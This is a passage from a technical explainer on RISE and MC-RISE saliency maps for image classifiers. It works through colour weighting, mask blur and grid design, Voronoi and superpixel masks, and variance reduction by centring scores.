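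In the one-region example, equally likely colours give Δ = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. With 90% red, Δ = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. The region looks much less important because it is usually painted red, which barely changes the classifier's output. The values for the two colours, 0.1 and 0.8, are the same in both cases only because no other region affects the output.

Usually the colour values change too, since the same probabilities determine how the masks paint the surroundings. Return to the dog, with f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.2ab. Suppose that its fur is red and that the classifier still recognises the body under red paint, so b is 0 only when the body is blue. Either colour hides the face. With q = 0.5, the results are:

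| Share of red | Face, red | Face, blue | Body, red | Body, blue | Δ of face | Δ of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 90% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The body's colour values stay the same, but its Δ falls because blue now has less weight in the average. The face's colour values change because, with more red paint, the classifier recognises the body in 95% of masks instead of 75%, and the face adds more to the score when it recognises the body.

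For this reason, a user can't find the Δ for a different mix of colours by reweighting finished colour maps. Reweighting the first row to 90% red would give the face 0.65, but the correct value is 0.69. The simplest solution is to choose the mix before drawing the masks.

Equal probabilities are a convention, and they can be awkward to change in software. The open-source toolkit xaitk-saliency includes MC-RISE, but its *MCRISEStack* has no setting for the colours' probabilities, only for the list of colours, the number of masks, the grid size and one masking parameter. A user who wants 90% red and 10% blue can list red nine times and blue once. The program then treats them as ten colours, and the average of the nine red maps has the correct weight, 1/(0.9q).

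The meaning of the masking parameter, p1, also needs checking. The documentation defines p1 as the probability that a grid cell is 1. xaitk-saliency's *Implementations* describes mask values close to 1 as unperturbed, but in the colour masks of Hatakeyama and colleagues, 1 means painted. The difference doesn't matter at p1 = 0.5. For any other value, a few masked images show which meaning applies.

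### How many masks each colour gets

Separate colour maps are noisier than a debiased map from the same number of masks. Hatakeyama and colleagues use 8,000 masks with q = 0.5 and K = 5. At a given pixel, about 4,000 masks keep the original and 4,000 hide it, but only about 800 show any one colour.

Suppose that the scores have the same variance σ² in every group, and take the difference between two plain group averages. The groups contain about Nq/K and N(1−q) masks, so the variance of the difference is approximately

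(σ²/N) × (K/q + 1/(1−q))

For five colours and q = 0.5, the bracket is 10 + 2 = 12, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for a debiased map. The standard error of a colour value is therefore √3, or about 1.7, times as large, and reducing it to that of the debiased map would take three times as many masks, or 24,000. Comparing two colours is even noisier because both groups are small, which makes the bracket 10 + 10 = 20.

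A larger q moves masks from the well-supplied kept group to the colours. Setting the derivative of K/q + 1/(1−q) to zero gives K/q² = 1/(1−q)², or

q/(1−q) = √K

For K = 5, q ≈ 0.69, so the mask keeps a pixel about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as often as it paints it any one colour. The same rule applies to clinical trials that compare k treatments with one shared control group. The standard errors are smallest when the control group is √k times as large as each treatment group, as Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*. The review *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits the rule to Dunnett.

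The gain is small for MC-RISE. At q = 0.69 the bracket is about 10.5 instead of 12, so 8,000 masks give the precision that would otherwise take about 9,200. Unlike in a trial, changing q also changes the quantity that the map estimates. It is better to choose q to suit the question and use more masks to improve precision.

Hatakeyama and colleagues used a smaller q, 0.1, when they applied MC-RISE to a network that finds the same person in different photographs. The network returns a distance d between two images instead of a class probability. They used exp(−d/d₀) as the score, where d₀ is the distance between the unmasked photograph and its best match, because a few very large distances would otherwise have dominated the sums. The small q leaves most of the person visible. But if they again used 8,000 masks and five colours, only about 160 masks show a given colour at a pixel. The bracket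 rises to 51, which roughly doubles the standard error compared with q = 0.5.

In most of these maps, painting any part of the body made the match worse. For some people, the effect was concentrated on the head or on green clothing. The signal was evidently strong enough to show these broad patterns, but small features may not be real.

### Reading the signs across colours

Each pixel now has K values, and Hatakeyama and colleagues explain how to read them together:

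| Values at a pixel | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Negative for every colour | The original texture supports the class, and its overall colour is not relevant |
| Positive for every colour | The original texture counts against the class, and its overall colour is not relevant |
| Near 0 for every colour | The pixel is irrelevant |
| Positive for some colour | This colour would support the class, but the image lacks it |
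| Negative for some colour | The original colour supports the class, and this paint removes it |
| Near 0 for some colour | The classifier treats this colour as similar to the original |

Their maps of road signs contain several of these patterns. On a sign with a white arrow, the map is negative on the arrow for every colour, so the arrow's shape seems to matter. Near the edge of the same sign, green and blue paint raise the score, so they infer that the bluish colour there is important. Most of their maps of ImageNet photographs look similar for all five colours. For a picture of a mobile home, painting the upper part lowers the score, and painting the fences in the lower part raises it.

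The signs alone, however, do not show whether the colour matters. In the one-region example, both values are negative, so the colour is irrelevant by the first rule, but blue paint lowers the score by 0.8 and red paint by only 0.1. The rule works only if the values are also of similar size, which Hatakeyama and colleagues check when they apply it to a road sign.

The rule can also fail when the original colour isn't in the palette. For example, if a classifier looks only for a patch of yellow and ignores texture, red, green, blue, white and black would all lower its score by about the same amount, and the rule would wrongly attribute the effect to texture. One remedy is to add the region's average colour to the palette. Painting the region in that colour removes the texture but keeps the colour, so a large drop in the score suggests that the classifier relies on texture, and a small drop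 suggests that it relies on colour.

Missingness bias can affect these maps too. If painting any cell lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the colour, all the colour values at a pixel fall by that amount, and an irrelevant pixel looks as if its texture provides weak evidence. The differences between the colour values are unaffected, so they are more trustworthy when there are enough masks to estimate them.

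Comparisons of size also need a common scale. xaitk-saliency's *MC-RISE Tutorial* explains a stop sign with the same five colours. The values for red run from −0.96 to 1.00, those for white run from −1.00 to 0.43, and every other map also reaches exactly 1 or −1. This suggests that the program divides each map by its own largest absolute value. If so, the signs are still meaningful, but −0.5 for red and −0.5 for white may represent quite different changes in the score. The tutorial also uses just 1,000 masks, of which about 100 show a given colour at a pixel.

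### A misread road sign

Hatakeyama and colleagues used MC-RISE to investigate why their classifier, trained on German road signs, had labelled a "Priority road" sign as "No vehicles", which is a white disc with a red rim. They made colour maps for both classes.

In the maps for "No vehicles", painting the centre of the sign any colour except white lowered the score. In the maps for "Priority road", painting the centre red raised the score strongly. The researchers concluded that the classifier would probably not have chosen "No vehicles" if the centre had been another colour. They suggested that the error came from a lack of red there, possibly because the photograph was overexposed.

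The first conclusion fits the maps well, but the role of red is doubtful. A German priority road sign has a yellow centre, so overexposure would have washed out yellow. The map could only show which of the five colours in the palette helped most, and yellow wasn't one of them, so red may have been the best substitute. A warm yellow such as (255, 190, 0) is closer in RGB values to pure red than to green, blue, white or black.

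In their supplement, Hatakeyama and colleagues repeat the road-sign experiment with K = 8 and the other settings unchanged, which leaves about 500 masks per colour at each pixel. The maps are broadly similar to those with five colours. For one sign, however, they find that yellow and magenta at the centre, as well as red, would make the classifier more confident. This supports the idea that a small palette can miss a helpful colour. But they compare that map with the maps of correctly classified signs, so we cannot tell from it what went wrong with the misread sign.

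A more direct test would be to paint the centre yellow in the complete photograph and run the classifier once. The colour maps are useful for deciding which edit to try, but they can't replace this test, because they average over images in which about half of the rest of the picture is also painted over.

In *Randomized Channel-pass Mask for Channel-wise Explanation of Black-box Models*, Hachiya and Nisawa (2024) also criticise MC-RISE mainly for making the user choose colours by hand. Their masks randomly keep or remove the red, green and blue channels of each pixel, so the user doesn't need a palette. If removing a channel sets it to 0, taking the blue out of a washed-out white centre turns it yellow, the colour missing from the five-colour palette. But a dark region stays dark whichever channels the mask removes, so this method could not show that a bright colour there would have helped.

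## Drawing the masks

The exact results so far assume that the draw keeps or hides each region independently. RISE does this only for the cells of a small grid, which it then enlarges and shifts to cover the image. As a result, neighbouring pixels tend to disappear together and most pixels are partly visible, and both effects change what the formulas measure.

### From a small grid to a full mask

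Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps:

1. Fill a small grid with ones and zeros. Each cell is 1 with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells, until it is slightly larger than the image.
3. Crop out a piece the size of the image, at a random offset.

For a 224 × 224 image, the grid is 7 × 7, so the nominal cell is 224/7 = 32 pixels wide. The enlarged grid measures 256 × 256 pixels, and the offset is between 0 and 32 pixels in each direction. Since seven cells stretch over 256 pixels, the actual cell width is about 36.6 pixels.

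They give two reasons for not masking each pixel separately. First, small changes to individual pixels can change a classifier's score a lot, as in adversarial attacks, whereas bilinear enlargement creates no sharp edges. Second, masking pixels separately allows 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ masks instead of 2⁴⁹, and they argue that a larger space needs more samples.

The second reason is right in practice, but the difficulty is that each pixel has a tiny effect, not that there are so many possible masks. The precision of an average depends on how much the scores vary, not on how many masks are possible. If n independent parts contribute equally to an additive score, the number of masks needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to n. Masking 50,176 pixels separately would then take about a thousand times as many masks as masking 49 cells.

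Programs differ in how they size, enlarge and shift the grid. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* also enlarges the grid to the size of the image plus one cell and shifts it by up to a cell. XAITK's *RandomGrid* fixes the cell size in pixels instead of the number of cells, so a larger image gets more cells, and shifts the grid by at most half a cell. Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise*, a version of RISE for object detectors, enlarges a 16 × 16 grid without blending, which leaves every mask pixel at 0 or 1. According to a comment in the code, this choice makes "a BIG difference".

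### Credit from the neighbours

In the three-region example at p = 1/2, the wall C gets the body's value of 0.20 if a single cell covers both.

Partial overlap gives partial credit. Let the mask values of B and C have correlation ρ, and let A remain independent of both. For two 0/1 values with the same p,

P[b=1 | c=1] − P[b=1 | c=0] = ρ

Seeing the wall thus raises the chance of seeing the body by ρ. The body adds 0.20 on average, so

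Δ(C) = 0.20ρ

If the mask treats B and C alike three quarters of the time, ρ is 0.5 and the wall gets 0.10.

The rule that an irrelevant pixel gets zero therefore fails under RISE. Its proof switches one pixel and leaves the others unchanged, but no change to a RISE grid can switch one pixel alone. The rule still holds for independent cells, so if the grid has hard edges and never shifts, a cell in which no pixel affects the score gets exactly 0.

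A weaker rule still holds for single pixels with any classifier. In a blended mask, a pixel gets an attribution of 0 if every relevant pixel is at least two cells away, horizontally or vertically. This is because, once the shift is known, the pixel's mask value depends on at most four cells, and if none of them influences a relevant pixel, that value carries no information about the score. With hard-edged cells, a distance of one cell is enough.

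### What a soft mask averages

The plain RISE formula estimates the average score with λ kept only if the masks consist of zeros and ones. As Covert and colleagues note, this interpretation requires ignoring the enlargement step. With soft masks the formula estimates

E[f·M(λ)] / E[M(λ)]

which is a weighted average over all masks. A mask in which the pixel is half visible counts half as much as one in which it is fully visible. At p = 1/2, a typical pixel is fully visible in only 1/16 of the masks, when all four surrounding cells are 1, and fully hidden in another 1/16.

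The debiased formula becomes a difference of two such averages, one weighted by M(λ) and the other by 1−M(λ). Take four masks with these values at one pixel:

| Visibility of the pixel | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.1 |

The average weighted by visibility is (0.9 + 0.35 + 0.25)/2 = 0.75. The average weighted by hiddenness is (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. The debiased value is therefore 0.40, whereas the difference between the fully visible and fully hidden cases is 0.8. The debiased value is smaller because the half-visible masks contribute to both averages, which brings them closer together.

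The regression slope is also 0.8, which is the covariance of score and visibility (0.1) divided by the variance of visibility (0.125). The debiased formula divides by p(1−p) = 0.25 instead, which equals the variance only if the mask values are all 0 or 1.

### How much variance the blending removes

We can calculate the variance for RISE masks if we idealise the grid slightly. We assume that the cells are exactly 32 pixels apart, that the grid continues beyond the edges of the image, and that the shift is uniformly distributed over one whole cell.

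Start with one direction. A pixel that lies a fraction t of the way from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next has the mask value

M = (1−t)b₁ + t·b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the cells' random zeros and ones. Each has variance p(1−p), and they are independent, so

Var(M) = [(1−t)² + t²] p(1−p)

The factor in brackets is 1 at the centre of a cell and 1/2 halfway between two centres. The random shift makes every t from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the factor averages 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The shift adds no variance of its own because the mean of M is p at every t.

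Bilinear interpolation does the same in the other direction, and the two factors multiply:

Var(M(λ)) = (2/3)² p(1−p) = (4/9) p(1−p)

At p = 1/2 this is 0.111 instead of 0.25, so the debiased weight gives only 4/9 of the slope for a single pixel. Multiplying the map by 9/4 would restore that slope, but the slope includes credit from neighbouring pixels, so it still isn't the effect of revealing the pixel alone.

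### The map as a blurred copy

An additive score shows exactly where the neighbours' credit goes. Suppose that

f = f₀ + Σ_μ g(μ) M(μ)

where g(μ) is the true contribution of pixel μ, and a half-visible pixel contributes half of it. Write D(λ) for the debiased value. It is the covariance of the score with M(λ), divided by p(1−p), so

D(λ) = Σ_μ g(μ) Cov(M(μ), M(λ)) / (p(1−p))

Two mask values covary only through the cells they share. In one direction, a cell's influence on a pixel falls in a straight line from 1 at the cell's centre to 0 one cell away. This gives a triangle, T(v) = 1 − |v|, with distance v measured in cells. For two pixels u cells apart, averaging the product of their influences over all shifts gives the overlap of two triangles:

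B(u) = ∫ T(v) T(v+u) dv

This is a *cubic B-spline*, a smooth bump made of cubic pieces:

B(u) = 2/3 − u² + |u|³/2 for |u| ≤ 1

B(u) = (2 − |u|)³/6 for 1 ≤ |u| ≤ 2

Beyond two cells it is 0. With both directions included,

D(λ) = Σ_μ g(μ) B(u_x) B(u_y)

where u_x and u_y are the horizontal and vertical distances between μ and λ in cells. The map is the true map of contributions blurred by a bump that reaches 64 pixels each way. At u = 0 the bump has the height 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, the variance factor from before.

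Hard-edged cells with random shifts replace the triangles by boxes. The overlap of two boxes is a triangle, so the blur reaches only 32 pixels. This table compares the two for a single relevant spot and for a large, evenly relevant object with a straight vertical edge:

| Horizontal distance | Spot, soft mask | Object's edge, soft mask | Spot, hard mask | Object's edge, hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
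| 0 pixels | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 16 pixels | 72% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 32 pixels | 25% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 48 pixels | 3% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 64 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages for a spot are relative to its peak value. Those for an object are relative to its interior value, with distance measured outwards from the object's edge. With soft masks, background 16 pixels outside a large object still gets a fifth of the interior value.

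The blur also limits a map's resolution. Two equal spots side by side merge into one peak if they are less than 4/3 of a cell (about 43 pixels) apart. Using more masks doesn't separate them, because they are merged even in the exact average over all masks.

The size of the values also depends on the grid. A single spot with an effect of 0.60 has a peak of 0.27 in the soft-mask map for any cell size. But if the evidence is spread evenly over a large object, D is the contribution of about one cell's area (1,024 pixels), so halving the cell width divides D by four. Absolute values are therefore not comparable between maps made with different grids.

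In real RISE masks, the 36.6-pixel cells extend the blur's reach to about 73 pixels. The shift covers slightly less than a cell, so the variance factor ranges from roughly 0.40 to 0.47 away from the borders. Near the borders, the factor depends on how the program interpolates beyond the outermost cell centres. Assuming additivity is a bigger simplification, because real classifiers often recognise a dimmed object almost as well as a bright one. A half-visible pixel can therefore contribute far more than half its effect.

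### Grid size

A finer grid gives a narrower blur, but each cell has a smaller effect, so measuring it takes more masks. Sakowicz compared four grid sizes, and also tried irregular polygons in place of the squares, on 200 ImageNet images with ResNet50, 4,000 masks and p = 0.5. Lower scores are better in the deletion test, while higher scores are better in the pointing game and in the insertion test, which restores the highest-valued pixels first.

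| Cells | Deletion, squares | Deletion, polygons | Insertion, squares | Insertion, polygons | Pointing, squares | Pointing, polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| 25 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.643 | 0.653 | 78.9% | 80.7% |
| 49 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| 81 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.661 | 0.667 | 85.9% | 83.5% |

For squares, most of the gain comes before 49 cells. Going from 16 to 81 cells also nearly doubled the spread of the insertion score between repeated runs, from 0.0145 to 0.0275. Sakowicz found that grids finer than 12 × 12 needed more than 10,000 masks to avoid noisy maps.

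*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that finer grids did not reliably help. It compared grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells a side for four networks, using 256 × 256 photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects. For a ResNet18 the deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.886, 0.893 and 0.839. For a small vision transformer they were 0.656, 0.989 and 0.914, so the coarsest grid did best by far. The paper concludes that coarse masks alone do not explain RISE's poor results on these images. That seems fair, but the experiment did not vary the number of masks, so noise may have cancelled the benefit of smaller cells. It also used 200 test images for the coarsest grid and only 50 for the others.

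There is no standard setting. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 6,000 masks on a 6 × 6 grid with p = 0.1, so each mask leaves fewer than four cells visible on average. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises users to report the number, size and stride of their masks, because mask size and stride limit the resolution of the map. It also warns that random patterns may not match realistic regions of tissue.

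A 7 × 7 grid is a reasonable start for an object that fills much of the picture. A finer grid is worth trying for small objects or fine detail if the number of masks can grow with the number of cells.

### Voronoi masks

The polygons in Sakowicz's experiment are the cells of a *Voronoi mesh*. The program scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest one. It then keeps a random selection of the cells, draws the mask at full resolution and applies a Gaussian blur. It uses many different meshes instead of shifting one grid. Sakowicz found that about 100 meshes were needed to match RISE and recommends 500.

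The largest test covered all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with 49 cells, p = 0.5 and 1,000 meshes. It used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16. Sakowicz set the blur's standard deviation to 9 pixels to match RISE's interpolation as closely as possible.

| Network and mask | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, squares | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 87.3% |
| ResNet50, polygons | 0.0917 | 0.6659 | 86.0% |
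| VGG16, squares | 0.0880 | 0.5971 | 86.0% |
| VGG16, polygons | 0.0807 | 0.6043 | 84.5% |

Polygons improved deletion by 7–8% and insertion by about 1%, but slightly worsened pointing. These figures are only comparable with each other, because Sakowicz's insertion score for ordinary RISE on ResNet50 is well below the 0.7267 that Petsiuk and colleagues reported. Sakowicz could not find out why.

The case for polygons is stronger when the cells are large. With 16 cells, polygons scored best on all three measures in the smaller test, probably because many irregular meshes provide more ways to fit a cell around an object.

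A cell boundary can also cut through an object, which Sakowicz calls *feature slicing*. Sakowicz drew a mesh by hand over a picture of several goldfish, with each fish in its own cell, and one fish scored clearly highest in the map. When an extra boundary cut through that fish, another fish scored highest. After the second fish was cut as well, the peak moved back to a part of the first.

The low keep probability in this demonstration, p = 0.125, made the effect severe. Suppose that the classifier returns 1 if a whole fish is visible and 0 otherwise. A fish in a single cell gets Δ = 1. If a boundary splits the fish into two halves, revealing one half changes the output only when the other is visible, so each half gets Δ = p = 0.125. At p = 0.5, each would get 0.5. Random shifts and multiple meshes vary where the boundaries fall, so that no object is cut in every mask unless it is larger than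 a cell.

### Blur strength

Sakowicz also tried 2,352 combinations of settings on two images, and was surprised that the strength of the blur mattered far more than the switch to Voronoi cells. RISE's interpolation ties the blur to the cell size, while a Gaussian blur can be set independently of it. Blurs weaker than RISE's generally gave better maps, but removing the blur almost entirely made the maps worse and less consistent between runs.

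The derivation of the B-spline suggests this is because a weaker blur mixes less of the neighbours' effect into each pixel and keeps the mask's variance closer to p(1−p). But with no blur, the classifier may react to the sharp edges that Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Blur may also explain part of the benefit of finer grids, since smaller squares come with a weaker blur. When Sakowicz held the blur fixed and increased the number of Voronoi cells, the deletion scores got worse, but two images are too few to settle the question. Sakowicz proposes testing ordinary RISE squares with an adjustable blur, but did not run that experiment.

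### Superpixels

The cells can also follow the shapes in the image, like the irregular segments, called *superpixels*, that LIME hides. If a program masks superpixels independently, with hard edges, the debiased formula gives the exact Δ of each one, and an irrelevant superpixel gets 0. However, all pixels in a superpixel share one value.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared squares with superpixels, using about 49 segments for each, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. They measured how much more of the classifier's score remains when the lowest-valued pixels are removed first than when the highest-valued ones are, so higher is better. With RISE's formula and one value per segment, squares scored 15.9% and superpixels 18.0%. Using the soft edges of the masks to give each pixel its own value raised these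 to 17.6% and 18.8%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to RISE. The squares were never shifted, because most of the other formulas tested cannot handle shifts. Fixed squares cut through the same features in every mask, whereas superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects. Shifting the grid might narrow the gap.

The attribution formula mattered little when the masks were random. With 4,000 or 8,000 masks, RISE, LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and a form of prediction difference analysis all scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies radar images of floods, cites a similar finding that segmentation and sampling can matter more than the formula.

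Superpixels also have drawbacks. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that they cut images along edges, which may be the features the classifier uses. Hatakeyama and colleagues chose RISE partly because superpixel explanations can change with how an algorithm divides the image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies for LIME on document images, where the segmentation determines which regions an explanation can single out.

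One compromise is to use superpixels of several sizes. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes MFPP (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid), which hides random fragments from coarse and fine segmentations. MFPP needs new masks for every image, while RISE can reuse one set.

### Restricting the random draw

Some designs reject masks that seem uninformative. With a 3 × 3 grid and p = 0.1, about 39% of masks hide the whole image. Sakowicz replaces masks that are entirely empty or full, since they cannot locate a feature. He found that maps then settled faster on coarse grids with a low p.

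However, the empty and full masks help set the zero point of a debiased map. In the example with three regions at p = 1/2, discarding these two masks leaves six. The three that keep the wall have scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, averaging 0.30. The three that hide it have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, averaging 0.57. The wall therefore gets −0.27, because a mask that shows it is now less likely to show the dog. This problem disappears on a 7 × 7 grid at p = 0.5, where empty and full masks practically never occur.

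Fixing the exact number of visible cells has a similar effect on any grid. With 49 cells and an additive score, an irrelevant cell gets a value of −1/48 times the total effect of the other cells. This error is small enough to ignore in most maps, but using more masks does not reduce it.

Pihlgren and Främling tested a more drastic restriction, replacing random masks with a fixed sequence that starts with nearly full and nearly empty images and works towards half-hidden ones until the budget runs out. With the largest budgets and RISE's formula, the sequence scored 17.8%, worse than the 25.6% for random masks. Two formulas, the average score when a segment is kept and the drop in the average when it is hidden, tied under random masks but scored differently under the sequence. Pihlgren and Främling attribute that difference to limited sample size, but the two formulas tied at every sample size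 when the masks were random, so the fixed sequence is the likelier cause.

Other methods change how they draw masks as they run. Hatakeyama and colleagues mention IASSA, an extension of RISE that uses the previous map to decide where to sample next. The weight for each pixel must then use the keep probability that applied when the mask was drawn.

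## Computing the estimate and deciding how many masks are enough

There are several ways to turn the classifier's recorded scores into pixel values, and some produce much noisier maps than others from the same masks and scores. The less noisy methods need few or no extra runs of the classifier.

### One pass over the masks

A program can build the map while it runs the classifier. It needs one running total per pixel, plus one more for each colour if it also makes MC-RISE maps:

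```
g ← average score over 100 trial masks
set D(λ) and V(λ,k) to 0 for every pixel λ and colour k

repeat N times:
    draw a mask, with M(λ) = 1 where it keeps the pixel
        and M(λ,k) = 1 where it paints the pixel in colour k
    apply the mask to the image and run the classifier
    e ← score − g
    D(λ) ← D(λ) + e × (M(λ) − p) / (p(1−p))
    V(λ,k) ← V(λ,k) + e × (K × M(λ,k)/q − M(λ)/(1−q))

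divide D and V by N
```

Everything about colours is unnecessary if you only want to compute debiased RISE. Subtracting the constant g from every score does not change the expected result, since the weights average to zero, but it can remove a lot of noise.

The pseudocode of Hatakeyama and colleagues doesn't use g. It keeps one total per colour for the painted pixels and a single shared total for the kept ones, then subtracts at the end, which saves some multiplication. It also computes M(λ) last, as 1 minus the sum of the enlarged and shifted colour masks. A program that enlarges and shifts the kept mask separately can easily produce values that don't sum to 1.

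Nearly all the time goes into running the classifier. Each run returns the outputs for every class, so one pass over the masks can accumulate totals for several classes, or for both the probability and the logit of one class, with little extra computation.

### What can serve as the score

The method can explain any single number that the program can compute for every masked image. A probability is easy to read and always lies between 0 and 1, which the sample bounds below require. A logit is unbounded, but it doesn't flatten out when the classifier is nearly certain. Readers who want to know why the classifier chose one class over another can use the difference between the two logits, whose map is the difference between the two logit maps.

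Object detectors are harder because they return a list of boxes that changes from mask to mask. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which scores how well the detector still finds one chosen object. It compares that object with every detection in the masked image and multiplies three numbers: the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area), the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object. An overlap of 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.7 give a product of 0.504. The mask's score is the highest product among all detections.

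*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* leaves out the class term to make D-RISE work with the default version of the YOLOv8 detector. The map then shows what makes the detector draw a box, which may differ from what makes it classify the object as a car.

A few large distances can dominate the sums. The score exp(−d/d₀) from the person re-identification test limits their effect. It is 0.37 for the unmasked photograph, 0.14 for a mask that doubles the distance, and 0.00005 for one that multiplies it by ten.

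The score can also be a physical quantity. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) applies RISE to Aurora, a weather model. One of its scores is the forecast humidity about 1,500 m above sea level, averaged over a box around Zurich. The masks blend parts of the global input map with a smoothed copy.

### Known p, actual counts or centred scores

The basic debiased formula divides by the known keep probability p. Wang and Jia instead use the counts actually drawn. They subtract the average score of the masks that hide a region from the average score of the masks that keep it. If either group is empty, the value is 0. A third option, called centring, still uses the known p but first subtracts the mean score from every score.

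The four masks used earlier to compare plain and debiased estimates show the difference. They keep {A, C}, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A}:

| Region | Exact Δ | Known p | Actual counts | Known p, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (face) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| B (body) | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| C (wall) | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The three methods agree on B and C because exactly half of the masks keep each of them. Three of the four masks keep A, and this surplus inflates A's score under the basic formula. Centring with the mean of the same sample multiplies the estimate's expected value by 1 − 1/N. This bias matters with four masks but not with 8,000, and taking g from separate trial masks avoids it.

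For the wall at p = 1/2, centring cuts the number of masks needed to about a third. Every weight is 2 or −2, so each squared term is 4f². The average of f² is 0.305 and the wall's Δ is 0, so each term has variance 4 × 0.305 = 1.22. With 8,000 masks, the standard error is √(1.22/8,000) = 0.0123. Subtracting the mean score of 0.45 from f lowers the average square to 0.305 − 0.45² = 0.1025, the variance to 0.41 and the standard error to 0.0072. Without centring, reaching that standard error would take about 23,800 masks.

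The extra noise arises because the masks, by chance, keep some pixels more often than expected and others less often. If every mask scored 0.9, the true map would be 0 everywhere, but the basic formula would still give each pixel a value proportional to this deviation. With 8,000 masks, these values would have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the user reuses the masks for other images, the same false pattern appears in all their maps, and the user could mistake it for a tendency of the classifier.

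Centring is essential when the score has a large constant part. Suppose a forecast temperature is about 280 kelvin and the masks change it by about 0.5 kelvin. With 1,024 masks at p = 1/2, the standard error is 17.5 kelvin without centring and 0.03 kelvin with it.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that the mean score is the best single constant to subtract at p = 1/2, in the sense that it minimises the expected squared error summed over all regions. At other values of p, one constant no longer suits every region. The best one for a given region is (1−p) times its average score when kept plus p times its average score when hidden. Dividing by the actual counts has the same effect as using this best constant for each region, apart from a tiny error in large samples. With 8,000 masks, the standard errors are:

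| Region and p | Known p | Known p, centred | Actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, p = 0.5 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Wall, p = 0.5 | 0.0123 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| Face, p = 0.1 | 0.0218 | 0.0158 | 0.0032 |
| Wall, p = 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |

So the counts are the better choice for masks of zeros and ones. The program then keeps totals of f, M(λ) and f × M(λ) and computes the two averages at the end. For soft masks, Koprolin and colleagues use the regression slope

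Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)(Mᵢ(λ) − M̄(λ)) / Σᵢ (Mᵢ(λ) − M̄(λ))²

where the bars denote averages over the sample. With hard masks this is exactly Wang and Jia's difference. With soft masks it divides by the variance that each pixel's mask values actually have, so it also corrects the loss of scale that blending causes.

Another common trick is following each mask with its opposite, which hides what the first one kept. Li and colleagues show that this helps the uncentred estimate whenever the score never changes sign, as with probabilities. It helps a centred estimate only if the scores of opposite masks are positively correlated or at most weakly negatively correlated. I would not count on this for images, because if one mask shows the dog's face, its opposite hides it. In the three-region example, the variances of the three regions' estimates add up to 3.26/N with the basic formula, 1.60/N with opposite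 pairs and 0.83/N with centring.

### Keep probabilities near 0 and 1

The average squared weight is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, 11 at p = 0.1 and 101 at p = 0.01. If the scores varied equally at every p, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large at 0.1 as at 0.5, and 5 times as large at 0.01. The figures for 0.9 and 0.99 are the same as those for 0.1 and 0.01.

In practice the scores also vary less near the extremes, because the masks become more alike. The wall's standard error with 8,000 masks shows both effects:

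| p | Known p | Known p, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.0057 |
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0060 |
| 0.5 | 0.0123 | 0.0072 |
| 0.9 | 0.0310 | 0.0082 |
| 0.99 | 0.1004 | 0.0085 |

Centring the scores keeps the error nearly constant as p changes, whereas a high p would otherwise make it very large, because large scores would be multiplied by large weights. For a purely additive score and an irrelevant region, the centred scores vary less as the weights grow, and the two effects cancel exactly. The cancellation won't be this exact for real classifiers, and at p = 0.01 only about 80 of the 8,000 masks keep any given region, so a few unusual scores can determine its value.

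Li and colleagues also bound the number of masks needed for the basic formula, and their bound grows as 1/min(p, 1−p)². This is pessimistic because it uses the largest possible weight, whereas the variance depends on the average squared weight, which grows only as 1/(p(1−p)).

### Sample bounds

A bound gives a number of masks that is enough whatever the classifier does. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of N independent terms that all lie in an interval of width R. The chance that the average misses its expected value by t or more is at most

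2 exp(−2Nt²/R²)

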